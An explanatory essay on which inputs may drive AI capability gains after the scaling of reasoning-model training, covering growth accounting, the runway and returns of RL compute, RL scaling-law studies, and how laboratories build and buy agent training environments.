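# What could drive AI progress after the scaling of reasoning models

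## What does it mean to say that something drives AI progress?

Most of the visible progress in artificial intelligence since about 2020 has come from large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now release stronger ones every few months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the usual explanation, which attributes these gains to large increases in data, algorithmic efficiency and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money.

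An input or a method drives progress when its growth accounts for a large share of the gain in capability over some period. For years the main driver was pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Since late 2024 much of the gain has come from reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length, and from longer reasoning when the models are used. Progress from these two sources may slow too, and several other drivers could replace them. Comparing the candidates requires some idea of how a model comes to solve a problem.

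### One problem, from pretraining to use

A typical school competition question is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. The last two digits of the powers of seven repeat in the cycle 07, 49, 43, 01. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second entry, 49.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Textbooks and forum posts contain many solved problems about remainders, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn something of the pattern, even though nobody teaches it number theory. If asked for the answer outright, this "base model" will probably produce two plausible digits. If it has learned only the cycle, picking from it at random is right one time in four.

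Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from there. The model makes many complete attempts at the problem, called "rollouts", and a checker, a short piece of ordinary software, compares each final answer with 49. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on an open model family that introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. An attempt that finds the cycle and reduces 2026 correctly earns the reward, but so does one that bungles the arithmetic and reaches 49 by luck. Over thousands of problems, sound methods earn the reward much more often than luck does, and that seems to be enough for the model to learn them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, notes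 that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct answers, not for good intermediate steps, and that long chains of useful reasoning emerged anyway.

In the older practice of RL from human feedback, people compare answers and the model trains on a noisy estimate of what they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that using a checker instead removes most of this noise, but that correct attempts may be rare. A model that never produces a correct answer gets only zero rewards and has nothing to learn from. Training this way is also limited to tasks that have a checker, and some tasks, such as writing a eulogy, are hard for a program to grade.

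A reasoning model is one that has gone through a lot of this training and writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made such models famous in September 2024, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the training process far more openly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first applied RL directly to its base model, with rewards only for accuracy and format. The resulting model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek instead began by training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL. Next, it selected the best of the model's own outputs, trained on those by imitation together with other data, and finished with another round of RL for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

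After training, people use the model, which engineers call inference. A company can get a better answer at this stage by using more compute, and doing so deliberately is called inference scaling. A reasoning model might write a few hundred tokens on the powers of seven, or it might write many thousands and check the cycle by a second method. It might also solve the problem 64 times while a program picks the most frequent answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. RL and longer chains of thought together therefore raised the score by 62 percentage points, and going from one attempt to 1,000 ranked attempts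 added another 19.

### Growth accounting

Economists divide a country's growth among labour, capital and a residual that neither explains. The same bookkeeping works, roughly, for AI models:

gain from an input ≈ its growth in orders of magnitude × the gain per order of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The formula uses orders of magnitude because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute grows by the same factor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write this as C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the return on compute, and b is the part of capability that compute does not explain.

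An input's share of progress therefore depends on its return and its growth rate, and the growth rate can outweigh the return. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has two inputs. Pretraining compute yields 10 points of capability per factor of ten and grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. RL compute yields only 6 points per factor of ten, but it starts at a thousandth of the pretraining compute, so the laboratory can multiply it by ten every four months, or by three orders of magnitude a year.

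| Period | Pretraining, points a year | RL, points a year | Total | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| While RL catches up | 6 | 18 | 24 | 75% |
| After it has caught up | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 38% |

The RL budget grows 2.4 orders of magnitude a year faster than the pretraining budget, so it closes the gap of three orders of magnitude in fifteen months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. RL still yields 6 points per tenfold increase in its budget, but those increases come more slowly, so extrapolating the earlier 24 points a year would overestimate the rate of progress by a factor of 2.5.

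Reasoning models have followed the same pattern in practice, though nobody outside the companies knows the numbers well. OpenAI said that o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute. Epoch estimated that R1's RL stage cost about $1 million, or roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term "crossover point" to describe when a new method is early on its scaling curve and makes big gains quickly. People disagree about how long such a phase can last, and Epoch thought in 2025 that it might end within about a year.

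Growth accounting is less exact than it looks. The return on compute, k, is hard to measure because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues got around this by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since the recipe stayed the same within a generation. They estimated k at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, a range wide enough to change the conclusion about what led progress. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch estimates, it accounts for about half of the yearly gain when k is 0.20 but less than a third when k is 0.12.

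The inputs also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 and its successors. Some of the gains from RL are therefore due to the pretraining that came before it, and no formula that adds up separate contributions can measure how much.

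Different inputs to AI progress can be compared by estimating how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* did this for o1 and a few other models. On three maths and science tests, reasoning training and longer thinking were together equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. The estimates range from 1x to 100x and depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. The gain was close to nothing on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

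### How the lead passed in 2024

By the end of 2024, prominent researchers doubted that pretraining could keep growing as it had. That December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "we have but one internet", The Decoder reported, meaning that chips and data centres kept growing but the stock of human text did not. Three months earlier, o1 had appeared, with scores that rose steadily with both RL compute and time spent thinking. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after the start of October 2024 was a reasoning model. This suggests that pretraining was weakening as a driver of progress and that the scaling of reasoning models, which started from a tiny base, took over.

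That is probably broadly right, but the capability curve alone would not prove it. When Ho and colleagues used a program to find the point at which progress sped up, the result was April 2024, five months before o1. The date may be wrong, because their method is rough and reported an acceleration 38% of the time on artificial data that had none. Or better data and ordinary improvements in late-stage training may already have sped up progress before any reasoning model came out, and reasoning gets credit for a change it only continued. The curve shows only the combined effect of several causes that were growing at the same time.

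Earlier progress is also hard to attribute to one cause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. If so, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was an indirect effect of more compute. But the experiments were small, and Epoch AI notes that the paper extrapolates their results across five orders of magnitude. Epoch's writer suspects that better data accounts for a good deal of the progress. A forecaster who credits algorithms will expect something different from the next few years than one who credits data or compute, though the same curve fits all three views.

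### The candidates

Most of the proposed successors to scaling reasoning models involve adding more of some input. Laboratories could build many more environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a checker that scores the result. They could also lengthen the tasks from minutes to days. Synthetic data, which models write or transform, could relieve the shortage that Sutskever described and make larger pretraining runs worthwhile again. Records of how a released model fared with its users could help train the next one. Video, robot recordings and world models (models that predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action) might provide kinds of experience that text lacks. At least in principle, we can apply the accounting above to each input by asking how fast it can grow, from what base, and how much a tenfold increase would improve models.

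Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights from new experience without losing what it already knows, would be a new way of learning, so there are no measured gains to extrapolate from. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that reasoning models came from pushing ten or a hundred times harder on an idea that already looked promising, whereas continual learning would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough. Some researchers think a long enough context, the text a model can take into account at once, would do much of the same job.

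AI-assisted research may make all the other inputs improve faster, if AI systems write code, run experiments and find better training methods. If it raised both growth rates in the last row of the table by half, the total would rise from 9.6 to 14.4 points a year, but RL's share would still be 38%. Because a multiplier can greatly change the pace of progress without changing the shares, it is the hardest candidate to detect by growth accounting. Its effect may also be smaller than it sounds, since new methods need compute for testing and often help only at large scale.

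### Two yardsticks

Showing that any of this raised capability requires a measure that stays useful for years. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, don't, because models reach the top of most of them within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's overview of June 2026, using the method in Ho and colleagues' paper. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, fitting this curve to their scores places all of them on one scale, including pairs that never shared a test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful.

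The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines different abilities into a single number. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reworking, splits it into four scores, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It estimates that models have passed every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but that human experts still lead in fluid intelligence. A new driver that raised only one of the four scores would have a much smaller effect on the ECI.

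METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, offers a measure with more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and its chance of success can differ between two-hour tasks. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

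The horizon is imprecise even for the kinds of tasks it was designed to measure. In a post for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Both measures also lean towards the kind of work on which RL with checkable rewards does best. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade, and, as the same METR author observes, anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment. The measures may therefore overstate how much the present driver contributes, and they could be slow to show the effect of a successor whose gains lie elsewhere, for instance in a model that gets better at a particular job the longer it does it.

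## How far can reasoning training still be scaled?

In the earlier invented example, RL compute caught up with pretraining and could then grow only as fast as the total budget. Epoch AI based its May 2025 forecast on the same reasoning, with RL compute growing tenfold every few months and total training compute growing about fourfold a year.

### The runway

A driver's runway is how long it can keep growing at its present rate before it meets a limit. For RL compute, the runway depends on G, the gap between RL compute and total training compute in orders of magnitude, and m, the number of months RL compute takes to grow tenfold. RL compute grows by 1/m orders of magnitude a month. Total compute grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.05 a month.

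runway in months = G / (1/m − 0.05)

With tenfold growth every four months, the formula gives 3 / 0.20 = 15 months for the example's thousandfold gap. Epoch's range of three to five months per tenfold step gives 11 to 20 months.

In 2025, the gap in compute between RL for reasoning and the largest training runs was a guess. Epoch put R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs at more than 10²⁶, a gap of at least 2.2 orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰. Both scored well, but they had first imitated reasoning written by stronger models (R1 and o3-mini), so their low RL compute is a poor guide to how much is needed to advance the frontier. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, getting the gap wrong by a factor of ten changes the date when it closes by only four months.

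Epoch had other doubts about its forecast. Suitable problems might run out first, and the experiments needed to find a good training recipe might cost far more than the final run. But better data and algorithms may have produced much of the early gain, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

RL training can still be scaled once it uses a large share of total training compute, but each further increase then raises the total much more. Let r be the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, training the whole model uses 1 + r units. Scaling up RL tenfold on the same base model raises the total to 1 + 10r, an increase by a factor of (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

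| RL compute relative to pretraining (r) | Total before | Total after tenfold more RL | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining (r = 0.01), scaling RL tenfold raises total training compute by 9%. When the two use equal amounts (r = 1), it raises the total 5.5-fold. If total compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about 15 months, even if the developer spends none of it on a larger base model. If pretraining grows in proportion to RL, each tenfold increase in both takes 20 months.

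### Ord's argument

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL compute also improves models much less than people had assumed. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME maths competition against RL compute, and the other plots it against the compute the model uses to think when answering. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic, and Ord reads each as covering a factor of about 100.

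A 100-fold increase in thinking length raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. RL's slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

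In a chart from the launch of o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases by four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the earlier figure. Ord also compares finished models. If his rule holds, ten times the RL compute should improve results as much as using about three times as many tokens, and o1 does need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. On tests of software repair and graduate-level science, o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but that tenfold increase is itself inferred from the rule, so the comparison can't confirm it.

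He then converts RL compute into pretraining compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates, one by Jones from 2021 and one by Epoch, that about 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same gain as 100 times the training compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude once more gives RL's price for a GPT-sized jump:

2 orders of magnitude of pretraining ≈ 3 of inference ≈ 6 of RL

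Ord estimates that by July 2025 companies had multiplied the compute used for RL by about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat this once RL costs as much as pretraining, because another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. A chart xAI released that month suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would require replacing every GPU with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity production. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase from the other companies, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

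In Ord's account, only inference scaling remains. He had found earlier that RL improved the first reasoning models somewhat at a fixed reasoning length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which RL had made productive. A company pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

### What the objections change

Ord links the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each unit of compute in RL. A rollout may run to thousands of tokens and yield a single right-or-wrong signal, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

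This can't explain the slope by itself. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of useful compute, and RL wastes all but one part in 10,000. Then

capability = s × log(C / 10,000) = s × log C − 4s

where s is the gain per order of magnitude. The curve shifts four orders of magnitude to the right, but each further tenfold still adds s. A constant inefficiency makes RL expensive to start. To flatten the curve, the inefficiency has to get worse as training goes on.

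The returns to RL compute get worse if rollouts lengthen. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the average rollout grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows as n², so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If capability rises with log n, it then rises half as fast with the log of compute as it would if rollouts stayed the same length. Longer rollouts could therefore explain why RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, but not why it needs three times as many, as in Ord's conversion.

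The difference is in an exponent, so it greatly changes how much compute is needed. If RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, a GPT-sized jump requires a millionfold increase in RL compute, which would take ten years at fourfold growth a year. If it needs twice as many, the jump requires a 10,000-fold increase and under seven years. If it needs one and a half times as many, the jump requires a 1,000-fold increase and five years. The same jump through pretraining takes a little over three years. All of these are slow by recent standards, but only the ten-year case looks like the end of RL as a source of progress.

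RL can also raise scores in ways that more inference cannot. Ord measured his slopes on questions where either kind of compute could raise the score. But a model's score usually levels off however long it thinks, and more RL can raise that level. If it rises from 60% to 80%, the old model could not have gained the last 20 points by thinking longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this argument about many of METR's long tasks. It also agrees with Ord that RL unlocks such tasks largely by making longer outputs productive, and that users then have to pay for those outputs.

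Epoch doubts that the cost of inference stays high for long. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold each year. That may be an overestimate, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Inference scaling may also have limits. Ord has since guessed that performance improves somewhat more slowly with extra inference once the reasoning outgrows the context window (about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol) and the model has to compress what it has already written.

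Epoch also objects that the evidence is thin. It consists of a few points on charts without numbers, all from one company early in its use of the method. Better training recipes could also steepen the slope, and in one comparison of open models a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. If frontier RL had improved that much since o1, Ord's two slopes would be about equal, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it has.

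Ord's estimate that using ten times the RL improves a model as much as using three times the tokens seems to fit OpenAI's first reasoning models. The millionfold figure deserves much less weight because it depends on an extra conversion between inference and training, and Jones derived his part of that conversion from game-playing agents, not language models.

### Measuring the curve directly

The comparison that Epoch pointed to comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who set out to give RL the kind of scaling law that pretraining has had for years. They ran RL on a model with 8 billion parameters, using about 53,000 maths problems, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm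 of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A and 1 for B, the pass rate is 40% at Cₘ, 56% at ten times Cₘ and 59.6% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute past Cₘ adds about 16 points, and the next adds about 3. Ord's slopes are straight lines through the middle of the curve, so they would miss this flattening.

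Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They first varied one design choice at a time in short runs and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then removed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, to measure its contribution. Most choices changed how fast the model's performance approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For instance, using higher numerical precision in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling of an early version from 52% to 61%. Such estimates had an error of about two points either way.

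The main test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and predicted the rest. The pass rate stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 hours. A second test used Llama 4 Scout, a larger open model from Meta that uses only part of its weights for each token, and fitted the curve up to 16,000 hours to predict up to 45,000. The predictions were good over a factor of two or three, but the argument about the runway concerns factors of a thousand or more, and the formula has not been tested over that range.

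The ceiling also applies only to one model trained on one set of problems, because the study added compute by repeating the same problems. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. Raising the maximum response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. So a developer could avoid Ord's flattening by capping response length, but would probably reach a lower ceiling.

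Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, so their growth must eventually flatten. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided this limit by using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, which has no maximum rating. They trained agents (not language models) at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and counted a win for whichever agent scored higher on the same level. Ratings rose by about 240 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 225 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would win about four times in five. Laws fitted to small runs predicted the ratings of runs up to 100 times larger, but the agents' average game scores did not extrapolate reliably. In Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues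 argue there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

### Where the next unit of compute should go

If RL needs a better base model to keep producing gains, developers have to decide how to divide their budget between pretraining and RL. Several groups studied this in 2026, using open or purpose-built language models with at most 8 billion parameters because repeating a training run dozens of times at frontier scale would cost too much. Their results are useful mainly for showing how the stages of training interact, and their percentages should not be applied to frontier models.

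Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games written as text, taught them a reasoning format, and then ran RL on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

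Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted the next token better, performed better after a given amount of RL. At high RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by performance. The slope g also rose with the number of pretraining tokens. In this setting, at least, the return on RL, which Ord treats as a fixed rate, depended on the base model. A smaller test on maths text, with one model design at 1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

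Under the fitted law, RL's best share of compute increases with total compute. It rose from about 20% for models of 50 million parameters to 28% for models of 680 million. Those shares correspond to r = 0.25 and r = 0.39, so a chess developer who had split compute equally between pretraining and RL would have used too much on RL.

Their results also complicate the argument that RL raises the limit on what a model can achieve by thinking. RL clearly improved the chance that a single attempt would solve a puzzle, but in all but the smallest models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would. More pretraining often improved that second chance more than RL did. On hard puzzles, RL led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The objection to Ord still stands, because 16 separate attempts are not the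 same as one much longer chain of thought, but the support for it is weaker than METR's tasks suggest.

Within the RL budget, compute goes to generating rollouts, updating the model and, if another model does the grading, running the grader. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared splits at equal total compute on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With simple rule-based checkers, the best runs for a 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of compute on updates. With a learned grader, they used about 44%, because the grader took part of the budget. It is hard to say which split is better, because the best runs under each kind of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 maths questions, a gap that chance alone could produce.

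Some gain may be available without more RL. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, took two saved versions of a model from the same finished run, one more accurate and one more concise, and combined the changes that RL had made to their weights. For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, combining them took well under a minute on one GPU and raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.4%, with slightly shorter answers. The headline gain, from 50.8% to 54.2% on the 2024 AIME, is four more correct answers out of 120. On code, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points over its best saved version on one test and nothing over the more accurate of the two combined versions on the other.

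Training on more attempts (rollouts) per problem eventually stops helping if the problems stay the same. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best number of attempts per problem for a given compute budget. That number rose with the budget up to a limit. With 6,000 fairly easy problems the limit was 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. With only 500 problems it was 256, and going to 512 made the model worse on new problems because it overfitted to the training problems.

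Very hard problems don't help much either. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 rollouts, so it usually has nothing to learn from. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, estimate that such a problem may need 10,000 rollouts or more for a stable signal. They instead showed a model with half a billion parameters several worked solutions to each problem, and moved a problem into RL only once the model solved it at least 5% of the time. Accuracy on 54 selected competition problems rose from 25% to 41%, but the score on a test of general reasoning barely changed. RL compute is therefore useful only on problems that a model solves some of the time, and each round of successful training leaves fewer of them.

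## Can more environments and longer agent tasks carry progress further?

To keep RL going, laboratories need a steady supply of new problems that their models solve only some of the time. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the model solves a task with probability p, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p), and the model learns from that variation. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when p is 0 or 1. In the survey *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, Zhang (2026) therefore advises builders to aim for tasks that the current model solves about half the time, and to keep re-checking the solve rate as the model improves.

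Many of the new environments are agent tasks, in which a model acts over many turns, for example by running commands, reading the output and editing files. A laboratory can add more of these tasks or make each one longer.

### How a bug fix becomes an environment

Suppose that a Python library for handling dates accepts 29 February 2026, which doesn't exist, and silently turns it into 1 March. A volunteer fixes the bug with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that also adds some tests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how the open SWE-rebench collection turns such histories into tasks. For this invented example, building the task and training on it would go roughly like this:

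1. A language model reads the repository's setup files and writes a recipe for installing the library as it stood before the fix. A program follows the recipe inside a container, an isolated package of software that runs the same way on any machine.
2. The program runs the volunteer's tests with and without the fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails without the fix, all the failing tests pass with it, and no other test breaks.
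3. The builder takes the fix out again, hides the new tests and writes an instruction, such as "Dates that don't exist should raise an error."
4. The training software starts 64 copies of the container, and the model works in each one separately. In one copy it may find the right function, reproduce the bug and change four lines. In another it may edit the wrong file and give up.
5. The software runs the hidden tests in every copy. Say 20 attempts pass and earn 1, while 44 earn 0. A common method subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.31, so each success counts +0.69 and each failure −0.31 when training adjusts the model's weights.

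Few pull requests pass the filtering. SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 and ended with 21,336 tasks. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each repository by installing a working version and breaking it, for instance by having a model introduce a subtle error. If an existing test catches the bug, the broken version becomes a task.

Running the attempts takes a lot of computing infrastructure, which DeepSeek seems to have. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's platform for sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents work. One training job may request 32,000 of them. A unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and has held about 380,000 at once. This is possible because a sandbox is mostly idle while the model decides what to do next.

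According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. At 64 attempts per task, one such unit could run the whole set in about half a day. The unit is also used to run evaluations and build new tasks, so this estimate overstates the capacity available for training. Even so, good tasks look scarcer than the capacity to run them.

### Who makes the tasks

The older kind of training data came from workers who labelled text and images for a few dollars an hour. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that today's models have outgrown it. Laboratories now pay lawyers, doctors and finance professionals, usually through agencies, to design tasks and write example solutions and rubrics (lists of grading criteria). Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, one of the largest of these agencies, at close to $1 billion.

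Kourabi and Patel also count more than 35 companies that sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A clone of a website such as DoorDash often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. That comes to several million dollars, very little compared with what labs spend on compute. OpenAI spends the most on data, but Anthropic uses more vendors, over a dozen they believe, probably to turn environments into a cheap commodity. Google owns Gmail, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't need to clone them. Most vendors sell under exclusive contracts, while Prime Intellect runs an open hub where anyone can share environments. Nearly all of this comes from SemiAnalysis's own sources, and the companies have not confirmed it.

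Open laboratories publish more, although their counts aren't strictly comparable. Huang and colleagues list kinds of task, from short programming exercises to security work and Android apps, and numbers of sandboxes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives numbers of tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90,000 | Real | Real |
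| Coding | 30,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| Web search | 150,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

Xiaomi's total of 320,000 is 13 times the number of coding tasks reported for V3.2, but only 28% of that total pairs a real environment with a real request. An automatic pipeline set up the coding environments and succeeded for 70% of the repositories it tried. Kourabi and Patel say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 instances at once, and they believe it also buys from Surge.

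Models increasingly build whole environments. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) used coding agents to build working imitations of ten applications, including a bank, an email service and a lodging site. Some agents wrote the software, and others tested it, grouped the failures by cause and made repairs. An application moved to the next stage only when tests confirmed at least 95% of the claims in its specification.

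This could make the $20,000 clone much cheaper, but much of the output has to be discarded. Zhang describes a project, Endless Terminals, that kept a task only if a strong model solved it at least once in 16 tries. This filter removed about half of the tasks that could be run.

### Does breadth turn into general skill?

AI labs hope that training models in enough environments will give them skills that work outside those environments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the best-known case for this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, researchers trained a separate language model for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think that RL is still at the earlier stage and that training on thousands of diverse environments would let models adapt to new tasks in the same way.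 They founded Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a stake in the answer.

One estimate of the work needed starts from DeepSeek's R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person about six years. Raising R1's RL compute a thousandfold, to the level of frontier pretraining, would take about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which the estimate rounds to 10,000.

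At five minutes each, 600,000 problems come to 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, so the thousandfold target is about 25,000 working years. If each of Xiaomi's tasks took a person one hour (a guess), the set would total 160 working years, about 1/160 of the target. If each took a week, it would total 6,400, about a quarter of the target. Longer tasks could therefore close the gap much faster than more tasks of the same length, provided that models learn as much from an hour of a long task as from an hour of short ones.

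To get that volume, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing program's behavior exactly from a detailed specification. The internet is full of software to copy, and checking a copy is simple in principle, although thorough tests take a lot of work. They don't expect this to teach management or open-ended planning.

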